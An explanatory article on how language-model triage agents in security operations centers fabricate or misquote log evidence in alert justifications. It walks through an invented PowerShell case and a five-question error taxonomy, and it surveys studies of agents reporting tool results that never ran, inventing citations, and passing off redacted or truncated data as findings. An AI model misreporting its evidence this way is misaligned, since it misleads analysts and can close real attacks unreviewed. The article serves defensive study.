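# Fabricated and misquoted log evidence in model-written security alert justifications

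## What an alert justification cites and where the records are kept

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts, which are notices that some activity matched a suspicious pattern. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of alerts at tens of thousands a day at operational scale, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Someone still has to look at each alert and decide whether to dismiss it or pass it to an analyst. This first decision is called triage.

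Some commercial products now use language models for part of this work, including a triage agent in Microsoft's Defender suite and another in Google's security platform. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* gives Google's own count, from June 2026, of more than 5 million alerts investigated. For each alert, the model produces a verdict, such as benign or malicious, and a justification, which is the text explaining its reasons. A justification consists of claims that can be checked individually, such as that a user was logged on, that one program started another, or that a search found nothing. Many of these claims cite evidence. Sometimes the cited evidence does not exist (fabricated evidence), and sometimes it exists but its content differs from what the justification reports (misquoted evidence). Catching either error requires checking the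 evidence itself, which is stored in different places for different claims.

### From detection rule to analyst

An alert starts as a log entry. Programs on every workstation and server log events as they happen, and a forwarding program copies the entries to the SIEM (security information and event management system), the searchable store of the organisation's security logs. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes SIEM products as collecting and normalising logs from many sources, then raising alerts mainly through correlation rules, thresholds and signatures. Normalising means rewriting entries from different products into common fields, so the stored record may not exactly match what the workstation wrote.

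A detection rule is a stored pattern that the SIEM compares with incoming events. Rule authors tend to aim for broad coverage because a narrow rule misses variants of an attack, but broad rules also match a lot of legitimate work. Tsegai and colleagues use the term "benign triggers" for alerts where the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate in that environment. The alert alone isn't enough to distinguish a benign trigger from an attack, so someone has to find out who was using the machine, what else ran on it, and whether the same thing happens every week.

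In a traditional SOC, the most junior analysts do this work. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes the routine, which the researchers learned by taking entry-level jobs in a university SOC. An analyst claims an alert, reads its addresses and timestamps, looks the addresses up in internal databases and outside services, writes the findings into a ticket, and either closes the alert as a false positive or sends it to a more senior colleague.

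Automated triage follows much the same steps, but faster. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent by default waits five minutes after an alert so that late events can reach the store, then takes about 60 seconds on average to investigate. If it classifies the alert as low-risk after an initial check of the alert's details and metadata, it ends the investigation there, so a justification written at that point is based on very little besides the alert itself.

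The analyst receives the verdict and its justification attached to the alert or to the incident that contains it. Some systems allow more than two verdicts. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), the model can answer malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. The last answer sends the case through another pass, with a maximum of two passes in total.

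### The kinds of evidence

The basic unit is the record, a single stored log event with its fields and identifier. For Sysmon, a monitoring component of Windows, Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* describes each event as a structured account of one observed action, giving its type, its time in UTC, the process involved and some context. When a program starts, Sysmon writes a "Process Create" event with the full command line, the parent process, cryptographic hashes and a unique process identifier. Every Process Create event on every machine has the event ID 1, which identifies the type of event. To cite a particular record, a justification needs the identifier that the SIEM gave to that record, or a label that leads to it.

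According to Microsoft's page, "No single event indicates malicious activity by itself," and a common event is not necessarily safe. A Process Create record can show that PowerShell ran at a certain time with a certain command line. Concluding that it ran for a good reason requires several records considered together.

The store also has gaps by design. Sysmon can log network connections, but Microsoft leaves that event type off by default because of its volume. A workstation with default settings therefore produces no Sysmon records of its network connections, although a firewall or another sensor may have logged them.

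A **process tree** shows which program started which. This chain often matters more than the command itself. PowerShell started by a software-update tool looks quite different from PowerShell started by a word processor that had just opened an email attachment. The tree is usually assembled from separate records. WendyWillner (2025) explains in a post for Google, *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation*, that Google's agent searches the stored telemetry for related process activity, builds a tree from what it finds and then summarises it. A claim about a process tree is therefore a claim about several records and the links between them. Process numbers alone don't link records reliably, because Windows reuses them. The number that belonged to an installer in the morning may belong to a browser in the afternoon. According to Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview*, Sysmon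 therefore gives each process a unique identifier for joining events, and it adds a session identifier that ties events to one logon session.

A **file hash** is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 hexadecimal characters, and changing one byte of the file produces an entirely different hash. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash are, for practical purposes, the same file. A citation is only useful if it's clear which file was hashed. Sysmon's process records contain the hash of the process image, which is the program file that is running (SHA-1 by default, with SHA-256 as an option). When PowerShell runs a script, the image is PowerShell itself, so the record contains the hash of Microsoft's program. The script's own hash has to come from another source.

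An indicator is a value that may reveal an attack, such as a hash, an IP address or a domain name. In a **threat-intelligence lookup**, the SOC sends an indicator to a service that collects knowledge about attacks, and the service returns what it has on that indicator. For a file, the widely used service VirusTotal returns, among other things, a summary of sandbox verdicts, which come from running the file in an isolated environment and watching what it does. Each verdict is suspicious, malicious, harmless or undetected. A model that writes "clean" has replaced the category with its own word, which could mean "harmless" or the much weaker "undetected".

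A VirusTotal result applies to only one indicator. In a case that Banstola and colleagues trace, 17 of 95 VirusTotal engines flagged a domain, but none flagged the IP address associated with it. Both results are genuine, and a justification could cite either.

A justification can also cite a **SIEM query**, a search over the stored records in a formal language such as Microsoft's KQL or Google's YARA-L. The query specifies the data to search, a time window and some conditions, and it may count or group the matches. It can support claims that no single record could, such as that something happened on many machines or that it never happened. If a query runs correctly and returns an empty result, this shows only that no record in the specified data and time window met its conditions.

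### How the model obtains the evidence

A language model only produces text, so it relies on a surrounding program, the harness, to query the SIEM. The harness gives the model the alert, a list of tools and a description of each tool's parameters. The model replies with a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The harness carries out the request, records the result and adds it to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a verdict and a justification instead of another request. Engineers call this loop an agent.

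Many systems standardise the connection with the Model Context Protocol, in which a client sends one type of request to list the available tools and another to call one. Tsegai and colleagues built their test environment on this protocol. Their models could retrieve alerts by rule, host and time, search events for a user name or IP address, count alerts by a chosen field, look for spikes and rare combinations, and match the SIEM's internal machine identifiers to hosts. Microsoft offers a tool for Sentinel that takes a plain-language description and returns the relevant tables and their structure, which helps the model write a valid query.

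Banstola and colleagues describe a full investigation by an agent. The alert reported that an internal machine had contacted an outside address, and a signature linked the traffic to a known command-and-control domain, which attackers use to control infected machines. The agent first pulled the matching network logs from Splunk, a SIEM product, and looked up the domain and the address on VirusTotal. It then searched Microsoft Sentinel for the internal address behind the traffic, looked up that address in the local DHCP logs (which list the device that held an address at a given time) to get a device name, and looked up the name in the company directory to find the owner. The final report called the machine likely compromised and recommended isolating it. Its few lines of prose drew on lookups in five systems, and each of the later lookups depended on a value copied correctly from an earlier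 result.

The model that gives the verdict may not have read the records. Eilertsen and colleagues use one call to plan the queries, a second to summarise the results, and a third to give the verdict from the summary alone. In a single-loop agent, the raw results stay in the model's context, but the model still writes out identifiers, times and counts again when it composes the justification.

The organisation has two stores of evidence. The SIEM keeps the records, and the harness, if its builders provided for it, keeps a transcript of what the model asked for and what came back. In the environment of Tsegai and colleagues, the transcript holds every query with its arguments and results. It shows an error message if the server rejected a query and an empty result if the query ran and found nothing, so a reader can tell the two apart. Threat-intelligence answers come from an outside service,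 whose answer today may differ from the one it gave on the day of the alert, so the transcript is the only evidence of what the model received.

### Why a false reason for dismissal matters more

An analyst is more likely to see a false reason for escalating an alert than a false reason for dismissing one. Microsoft's agent leaves an incident open for an analyst if it judges the alert to be a real attack, but if it judges the alert to be a false alarm, it classifies it as a false positive and resolves it. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a real attack could continue undetected. Each of the five common agent designs they tested dismissed at least 40% of the attack-related alerts.

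In another ticket from the university SOC, an alert flagged a possible SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request. The agent trusted the signature and the VirusTotal detections, called the alert malicious and recommended isolating the host. An analyst read the report and told the agent to look at the actual traffic. The request was for an ordinary image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the agent changed its conclusion to a likely false positive. Correcting the error took some of the analyst's time. If the agent had instead made the more serious mistake of dismissing a real injection as a web crawler, a SOC that closes such alerts automatically would have had no reason to reopen the ticket.

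False escalations use up analysts' already scarce attention, and they can do direct damage where a SOC has tied verdicts to automatic responses. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* describes playbooks that isolate a host or suspend an account based on the agent's output. But an employee whose laptop drops off the network will usually complain within the hour, so this kind of error tends to be discovered sooner than an intrusion filed as routine maintenance, which nobody complains about.

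The label can also mislead. According to WendyWillner, Google uses "False Positive" to mean that the agent found no substantial evidence to support additional review. An analyst could easily take it to mean that the agent had shown the activity to be harmless, which is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

### An invented case: PowerShell on WS-114

In this invented example, an encoded PowerShell command runs at 09:14 UTC on a workstation named WS-114. PowerShell is the command shell and scripting language that comes with Windows, and it accepts commands in Base64, an encoding that turns any data into plain letters, digits and a few symbols. Administrators' tools use Base64 to avoid problems with quotation marks and special characters, and attackers use it to hide commands from casual readers and simple text-matching rules. A detection rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert, and a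 model investigates. The model's verdict is benign, and its justification contains six claims.

| Claim | What the model wrote | Cited evidence | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User j.lee was logged on | Record E1 | Logon records in the SIEM |
| 2 | The software-deployment agent started PowerShell | Record E2 | Process-creation records in the SIEM |
| 3 | A deployment job began at 09:12 | Record E9 | The deployment system's log, as stored in the SIEM |
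| 4 | Threat intelligence rates the script's SHA-256 hash clean | No label | The harness transcript and the outside service |
| 5 | The same command ran on 42 hosts last week | Query Q1 | The transcript, and the SIEM for a repeat of the query |
| 6 | No outbound connection followed | Query Q2 | The transcript, and the SIEM for a repeat of the query |

The deployment agent in claim 2 is a program that installs updates on the company's machines and is unrelated to the language model. Together, the claims describe an ordinary rollout. The IT department started it at 09:12, and two minutes later its tool ran a script on WS-114, as it had on dozens of machines the week before. The script is known and unremarkable, and it contacted nothing outside the company. An analyst with a long queue would probably accept this explanation and go to the next alert.

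## How cited evidence goes wrong, and why

The justification for WS-114 describes a rollout that never happened, as anyone who opened the cited evidence would see within minutes. Record E9 does not exist. In record E2, the parent process is winword.exe (Microsoft Word), not the deployment agent. The threat-intelligence service returned "not found" for the script's hash, but the model wrote "clean". Query Q1 matched 42 events, but from only 2 hosts. Query Q2 returned no results, but it searched network logs that WS-114 does not send to the SIEM. Only claim 1, about j.lee's logon, is sound.

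In the corrected account, Word started an encoded PowerShell command that ran a script the service had never seen. The same command had run on two machines the week before, not dozens, and nobody knows whether the script contacted an outside address. An analyst who knew this would suspect a malicious attachment and keep the alert open.

### Five questions for sorting the errors

A check that catches one of these errors can miss another. For example, testing whether every cited label leads to a record would catch E9 but miss E2. Anyone who builds such checks therefore needs to know which kind of error each one is meant to catch. The questions below go in order, and the first "no" identifies the kind of error.

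| Question | Error if the answer is no | In the WS-114 case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the cited record exist? | Fabricated record | E9 does not exist |
| 2. Does it belong to this host and time? | Misplaced record | No example; E1 would be one if j.lee had logged on to WS-141 instead |
| 3. Does the quoted field match? | Misquoted field | E2 has winword.exe as the parent |
| 4. Did the query or lookup return what the model reports? | Misreported result | The hash lookup returned "not found"; Q1 returned 42 events on 2 hosts |
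| 5. Does the result bear on the claim? | Irrelevant evidence | Q2 searched logs that WS-114 does not send |

A claim that cites a record skips question 4, and a claim that cites a query or a lookup starts there. If the answer to question 4 is "no", the model either misquoted the result of a query the harness ran or fabricated a result for a query the harness never ran. In the second case, the transcript contains no such call. The errors about the hash and Q1 are both misquotations. In Q1 the model got the number right but attached it to the wrong noun, so a check that only looks for "42" in the result would miss the error.

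Unlike the others, Q2 is neither fabricated nor misquoted, because the query ran and found nothing, as the model reported. But it can't support the claim, because a machine that sends no network logs produces an empty result whether or not it connected to anything. In Tsegai and colleagues' triage system, one component challenges the proposed verdict and can object either that collected evidence conflicts with it or that evidence is still missing. E2, read correctly, conflicts with the benign verdict on WS-114, while Q2 shows that evidence is missing, which a search of the firewall's logs might supply.

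*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) also sorts agent errors by the first condition that fails. This has the advantage of counting each faulty claim only once, but it hides later faults, so anyone who repairs a claim has to ask the remaining questions again. For instance, if the model corrected the parent process in E2, the corrected record would no longer support the benign verdict.

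Identifying the type of citation error does not reveal its cause. If a model cites E9 and no evidence item has that label, the model may have made the label up or written E9 in place of E4. Each proposed cause needs its own evidence, which is much stronger for some causes than for others.

### Copying identifiers and hashes

A language model writes a hash the way it writes everything else, predicting a few characters at a time from the text so far, because it has no paste function. One wrong character makes the hash useless, even though a sentence can keep its meaning with a slightly different word.

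*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven open-weight models could copy lists of decimals such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 exactly into Python code. With 100 numbers, about 41% of the runs were perfect. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was. Much of the loss came from runs that broke down completely, such as the 45% of 300-number runs that contained none of the expected values. An alert justification quotes perhaps a dozen values, and the strongest model tested, gpt-oss-120b, copied every number correctly in every 100-number run.

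Stronger models do better still on random text. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models on strings of up to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost flawlessly but often failed on strings made of long runs of one letter, writing too many letters or stopping too soon. A SHA-256 hash is far shorter and looks just as random, so it should be one of the easier things for such a model to copy.

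Copying errors seem to come from repetition in the input. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that accuracy fell as more exact repeats remained in the input. They conjecture that a model looks for an earlier place in the source that follows similar characters and writes whatever came next there, rather than keeping count of its position. If the same characters occur in several places, it may continue from the wrong one.

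A user of OpenAI's developer forum posted a possible example in a thread titled *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs*. The model had to repeat an identifier whose fourth group was "abf5" and whose last group ended in "ab1". It ended the last group with "abf5" instead. After writing "ab", it apparently continued with "f5", as in the earlier group. This is one anecdote about a small, older model, but it fits the conjecture.

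Log data repeats a lot, mostly between records. A page of search results may show thirty rows with the same host, the same user and nearly the same timestamp. If the conjecture also holds for logs, a model could start copying from one row and finish with the value from a neighbouring row, producing a well-formed identifier that belongs to a real but different record. This is an inference, because neither Guo and colleagues nor the experiments that Wen and colleagues describe used security logs. Copying errors are well documented for long and repetitive text, but they are a less convincing explanation for one wrong hash from a current frontier model.

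### Failed and shortened tool results

A better-supported cause is a tool result that looks usable but isn't. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as a question asking for an account's balance. The model had to call a tool to answer, and the tool always returned something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value the result could not support or declined for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent policy. With a typical deployment prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers to 14.1% of the 688 questions within the tools' declared purpose. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned.

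| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| A garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error or a timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model reported the failure honestly whenever the status line showed it, but went wrong when it had to detect the failure without that help.

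Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, reached a similar conclusion with longer tasks. They had four agents work with real files and databases and injected nine kinds of fault, over 2,100 runs. About 17% of the runs ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was highest, at 38.3%, when the fault was a shortened but plausible result. In one such run, the agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system denied permission, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure.

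The two studies report very different rates for shortened results, 3.5% in one and 38.3% in the other, probably because of what remained after the cut. Sethi and colleagues cut the response before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing. In the revenue example, the remaining rows looked like a complete table. Kaynar and colleagues also tested this more directly by keeping the fault at the same point and changing only the returned content. Models fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit denial. For the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between partial data and a denial was slight (37% against 33%), so a clear error message does not protect every model.

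In a mechanism called silent ingestion, the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it. When the fault left the data partial or malformed, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Asking the agents to act without writing out their reasoning raised the fabrication rate across all faults from 17.3% to 25.6%, presumably because an agent might otherwise note in its reasoning that a result looks incomplete.

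In a SOC, this can happen without any fault, because harnesses routinely shorten results. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) compares several agent harnesses and reports that each cuts long tool output at its own size and place. Some keep the beginning, some the end and some both, and some give the model a summary that another model wrote. A harness that cut the result of Q1 just after the total would have left the model with the number 42 and no list of hosts. It can be hard to establish afterwards whether a cut happened. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports a test of a 30,000-byte limit that was inconclusive because the archive held only 2,000-character previews of the tool results.

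A harness can also shorten results later in an investigation. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes one that shows new results in full, then shortens older ones in stages as the model's context fills up, while the stored conversation stays complete. By the time the model writes its justification, the first records it read may be stubs. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, found that this does little harm as long as the model can look the fact up again. When it could not, one model's success fell to chance, while a model from another provider gave no answer. The model can look up most SIEM records again, but it cannot retrieve a threat-intelligence answer that has changed since the alert, so it is more likely to guess there.

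A lookup can also hide a second match. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a retail benchmark in which two customers matched the same search. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account. Showing the agents every match reduced the error. The same error can occur in a SOC when two laptops held the same IP address on the same morning. If the lookup returns only the wrong laptop, the model will cite a real record of the wrong machine. Question 2 is meant to catch this error.

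### Placeholders left by anonymisation

An organisation that sends its logs to an outside model may first replace user names, host names or passwords with placeholders. Some harnesses also mask secrets automatically. *Say Shibboleth* reports that Hermes Agent keeps the first six and last four characters of anything shaped like a key and replaces the rest with an ellipsis, while OpenCode and Claude Code mask nothing. When values are masked, the model has to write a justification about values it has never seen.

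The figure of 45.3% for "[REDACTED]" is the nearest evidence on what happens next, but it combines two behaviours that Sethi and colleagues count as fabrication. The model may invent a value, or it may pass the unusable content on as if it were the answer. An analyst who reads "User [REDACTED] was logged on" can see what is missing, whereas a plausible invented user name looks like any other finding. The rate fell to 30.2% when the researchers removed the prompt's instruction to base the answer on the value that the tool returned.

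That benchmark used values like account balances and stock quantities, not log fields. Masked logs seem likely to cause the same problem, and a half-masked key may make a model even more likely to fill in the middle, but the benchmark doesn't establish either point.

### Results that never arrived

Models sometimes report a result when no tool ran. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) calls an agent's claims to have completed steps it never performed "execution hallucinations". Gurram tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The share of runs in which the agent reported a tool result without executing any tool call ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These figures are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a model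 judge flagged.

The harness contributed a lot to the fabricated evidence. It let the model write a tool request and the final answer in a single response, then accepted the answer without running the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs with no executed tool call. In those 462 runs, the model generated the tool's output itself. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling interface.

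A small pilot with real tools suggests that the simulated tools did not cause the fabrication. Over 320 paired runs with four OpenAI models, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. A greater limitation is that these models are old by late 2026, and a harness that separates requests from answers would prevent most of what Gurram saw. His study still shows that people can mistake invented results for real ones. Three people labelled a sample of the runs as correct or incorrect, with only a description of the task to compare against. In eight of those runs, the agent had executed no tool and described a plausible result, and most of the labellers accepted it.

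When a model has received no log data, the usual explanation for the values it cites is that it fills in what normally appears in that position. Claim 3 fits this explanation well. A deployment job usually begins shortly before a deployment agent starts an encoded PowerShell command, so "09:12" is a plausible time to write. A made-up private network address also looks right because most organisations use the same few ranges.

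The explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in its introduction, without a measurement, of a model that has seen a tool named "delete_file" many times and then calls an unregistered "wipe_disk" tool. The survey likewise mentions agents that make up parameter values because they wrongly assume the task is solvable. Gurram's runs show that models write results in advance, but not where each invented value came from.

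### Formats that demand a citation

A template may require evidence for every claim, and a model that has none may then invent a label, such as E9, that looks just like the real labels E1 and E2. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a design for sorting money-laundering alerts, requires at least one evidence reference in every paragraph of the model's rationale. It also requires the model to list contradicting or missing evidence separately, which lets the model report a gap instead of inventing a reference, and to cite only the labels on the evidence it received. The design is an example of the format, not evidence that the format causes invented labels.

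Sethi and colleagues come closest to such evidence. They found no instructions for handling tool failures in the prompts of nine agent frameworks. They then added a short instruction to their own prompt that required the model to write a line with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. They fell only to 6.54% when the model was instructed to verify the result but given no named alternative to answering. Sethi and colleagues think the model needs a permitted way to say that it has nothing.

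This is a large effect, but the added instruction also lists most of the failures in the benchmark, including "a redacted placeholder", so some of the gain may come from the list. They did not vary whether the model had to give citations, so applying their result to alert justifications is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. If a template has a field for evidence and no accepted way to write "none found", the model is in much the same position as the one that had to state a balance it never received. If invented labels still appear after the template permits "none found", something else must be producing them.

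### When the log itself is wrong

A model can quote a record perfectly and still be wrong, because the record is wrong. The workstation's clock may run five minutes fast, or the SIEM may have put a value in the wrong field when it normalised the entry. An attacker can also falsify a record, for example by using a known Windows technique to start a process under a false parent, which then appears in the log. If an attacker had done this on WS-114, so that E2 really did list the deployment agent, claim 2 would pass questions 1 to 3 and still be false.

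When a justification matches the log store but the store does not reflect what happened, the fault is in the logging. A grounding check cannot find this fault because it only compares the justification with the store. Recording the case as fabricated or misquoted evidence would be a mistake. Changing the model or its prompt would not help, but a different sensor, such as the deployment system's log, might.

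The boundary is less clear when something goes wrong between the store and the model. In another of Gurram's experiments, the harness secretly changed one argument of the agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, and returned the result for Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. It was rare for an agent to notice the error and repeat the call. An agent that reports Manchester's temperature has quoted its evidence correctly, but the evidence is about the wrong city, as the log of the executed call shows. In a SOC, the same fault would show up at question 2 as a result for the wrong host.

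The revenue total of $32,000 is a similar case. The agent correctly added up the rows it had, but Kaynar and colleagues count the total as fabrication because they compare answers with the truth. If the SIEM held all the rows and the harness dropped half of them, repeating the query would expose the error. If the missing rows had never reached the SIEM, repeating the query would return the same half and appear to confirm the total. A fabrication rate measured against the truth can include both situations, so it does not directly estimate how many errors a comparison with the stored logs would catch.

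## How often models invent or misreport security evidence

Most measurements of these errors come from related tasks, such as finding an IP address in a program or picking the malicious files out of a sandbox report. Researchers have also tested models on real and simulated alerts, but they measured how long triage took or whether the verdict was right. None of these studies gives a rate for false evidence in the justifications that a working SOC receives.

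A single error rate often combines errors that call for different checks. A model may leave out a malicious file, in which case there is no claim to test. It may also invent evidence, such as an address that appears nowhere in its input, or misinterpret evidence by reporting a real but harmless file as malicious.

### Addresses hidden in code

The clearest figures for invented indicators come from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) put an IP address into each of 336 ordinary JavaScript programs and hid it in 12 ways. In the easier versions, they encoded the address in Base64, gave the variables meaningless names or added code that never runs. In the eight hardest, they encrypted it with XOR (a very simple cipher) or AES-256 (a strong one) but left the key in the program, so a patient reader could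 still recover the address. Including the plain-text versions, there were 4,368 programs.

The model had to answer YES, NO or DON'T KNOW when asked whether a program contained an address, and to give the address if it answered YES. Every program contained one, so the only possible false finding was a wrong address. Morales and colleagues call these wrong addresses hallucinations and calculate their rate as a share of all queries. The rate is higher as a share of YES answers.

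| Model | Queries | YES answers | "Don't know" answers | Wrong values per query | Wrong values per YES answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4,358 | 38.5% | 0 | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4,362 | 38.6% | 37 | 0.23% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,358 | 38.5% | 94 | 0.11% | 0.3% |
| Grok-2 | 4,357 | 35% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Command-R7B (Cohere) | 4,323 | 22.8% | 625 | 0% | 0% |

The last column is more useful because an analyst sees only the addresses a model reports. By that measure, about one in eight of the addresses Gemini reported was wrong.

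Sethi and colleagues' work on failed tools suggested that models give fewer false answers when the prompt lets them say they have nothing to report. The "don't know" column gives this idea only mixed support. Command-R7B used the option 625 times and never gave a wrong address, but Grok-2 also gave no wrong addresses without ever using it.

Of the 225 wrong values that Morales and colleagues list, 206 are the same private address (one for use inside a local network), 192.168.17.101. The Claude and GPT models gave only about 15 wrong values between them, so nearly all of the 206 must be Gemini's. Morales and colleagues think a model that cannot decode the hidden value gives a private address as a plausible default. They also mention that a model may decode part of the value and get the rest wrong.

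Gemini's totals seem to fit faulty decoding better. Morales and colleagues report that Gemini answered YES for all programs in the five unencrypted sets and almost never for the eight encrypted ones. Five of thirteen sets is 38.5%, which matches Gemini's share of YES answers. If that pattern holds, most of its wrong addresses came from programs where the address was in plain text or only lightly disguised, so Gemini had the information and misread it. This is a guess, because Morales and colleagues don't break down the wrong values by set.

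A few of the other wrong values, including "N/A", "Encrypted data" and Wikipedia's domain, are not really inventions. The domain may have come from a link in a code comment. A program that accepts only well-formed IP addresses would reject all three.

The test resembles one part of alert triage quite closely. The PowerShell command on WS-114 is in Base64, and a model that decodes such a command without a tool could report an address that is one digit off. In most other ways the test is a poor guide to alert justifications. The models are old by late 2026, they had no tools, and each had to read only one short program. Every program also contained an address, while in triage there is often nothing to find, so the test does not measure how often a model makes up an address when none exists.

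### Indicators in sandbox reports

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threat intelligence research with some experiments of its own, tested newer models. The researchers ran 49 malware samples in a security vendor's sandbox, then used four of the resulting reports to tune their prompts and the other 45 for the test. A sandbox report lists thousands of events, mostly ordinary system activity, and the model had to pick out the files, registry keys and network addresses that pointed to the malware. Two analysts had labelled 1,472 such indicators.

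| Model | Indicators reported | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 470 | 365 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 508 | 363 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| GLM 5.2 | 912 | 461 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Precision is the share of the reported indicators that were correct, and recall is the share of the labelled indicators that the model found.

The low recall means that the models omitted many indicators. An average report contained about 33 labelled indicators, and a model returned roughly 10, counting both correct and incorrect ones. The omissions may matter less in practice than these figures suggest, because many of the labelled indicators were nearly identical file paths from a single behaviour. But the models also tended to choose values that looked malicious and miss ordinary-looking ones, such as a file that the malware had changed in a legitimate program's folder. This would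 matter in a SOC, where the one record that contradicts a benign verdict may look ordinary.

The precision figures are harder to use. Between 22% and 49% of the reported indicators were wrong, but Vasan and colleagues don't separate values that appeared nowhere in the report from real values that were harmless. Most were probably harmless values, since the reports contained many real values that a model could wrongly select. A simple rule that reported every recorded item returned 15,019 items across the 45 reports.

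The study's counting method also misses invented values. The researchers ran each report through the model three times and kept an indicator only if it appeared in at least two runs. A made-up hash would rarely come out the same twice, so this filter would remove most of them before scoring. A SOC that runs its model once per alert has no such filter, so its share of invented values could be higher than any reported in this study.

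### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Security teams often describe an attacker's behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques. In a second experiment, Vasan and colleagues asked the same models which of these techniques the sandbox reports demonstrated. Claude Opus 4.8 found 227 of the 254 cases the analysts had labelled, but it also named 161 techniques that the labels did not support, which is 41% of everything it named. The unsupported share was 34% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM 5.2. The models that named fewer unsupported techniques also found fewer of the real ones.

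An unsupported technique exists in the catalogue, and the events in the report are real, but they don't show that the attacker used the technique. The models seemed to know the techniques well enough but had trouble judging whether the events in a particular report were sufficient evidence. For ten techniques, every model missed the technique in reports where the analysts had labelled it and named it in others where they had not. The labels also depend on judgement. Two analysts made them independently and then settled their differences, but a third might accept some of the "unsupported" techniques.

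A justification makes the same kind of claim whenever it interprets a set of records, for example by saying "This was a routine deployment". The rates for techniques don't transfer directly, because naming one technique from a catalogue of hundreds is a narrower claim than calling something "routine". But they make it unwise to assume that a current model's interpretation follows from the records it quotes.

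Another experiment is closer to a test of whether models misquote evidence. The models received an analyst's findings on four intrusions and had to write them as a file in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat intelligence. Every file contained all of the techniques and indicators from the findings, which agrees with the evidence that current frontier models copy short values well. The models did much worse at recording the links between items, such as which hash belongs to which program.

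| Model | Links written | Correct | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 34 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 38 | 43% |
| GLM 5.2 | 73 | 38 | 48% |

Two of the models found all 38 correct links but added nearly as many wrong ones. In some cases, a model linked one program's hash to other programs as well. The hash and the programs were real, and the file was valid STIX.

Four intrusions are a small sample, and the models may have added links because a STIX file with many links looks complete. Still, the justification for WS-114 would contain the same error if it gave PowerShell's own hash as the hash of the script. When building checks, the links between values probably deserve more attention than the values.

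### What researchers call a hallucinated indicator

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on published articles about attacks, using a benchmark based on the daily work of a threat-intelligence team at a large technology company. One task was to extract indicators, with 1,310 labelled ones to find. Precision was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for o3-mini. The researchers also trained two models further on security data. The one based on GPT-4o reached 0.88, and the one based on the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.69. Between 12% and 31% of the indicators that the models reported were therefore wrong, but these figures again combine different errors and don't show how many indicators were invented.

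The paper's example of a "hallucinated" indicator shows how loosely the word can be used. An article contained a commit ID, which identifies one version of the code in a software repository, and the model reported it as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. The two look alike, and the model appears to have copied the value from the article and only mislabeled it. In alert triage this would count as misquoted evidence, and searching the article for the value would not reveal the mistake.

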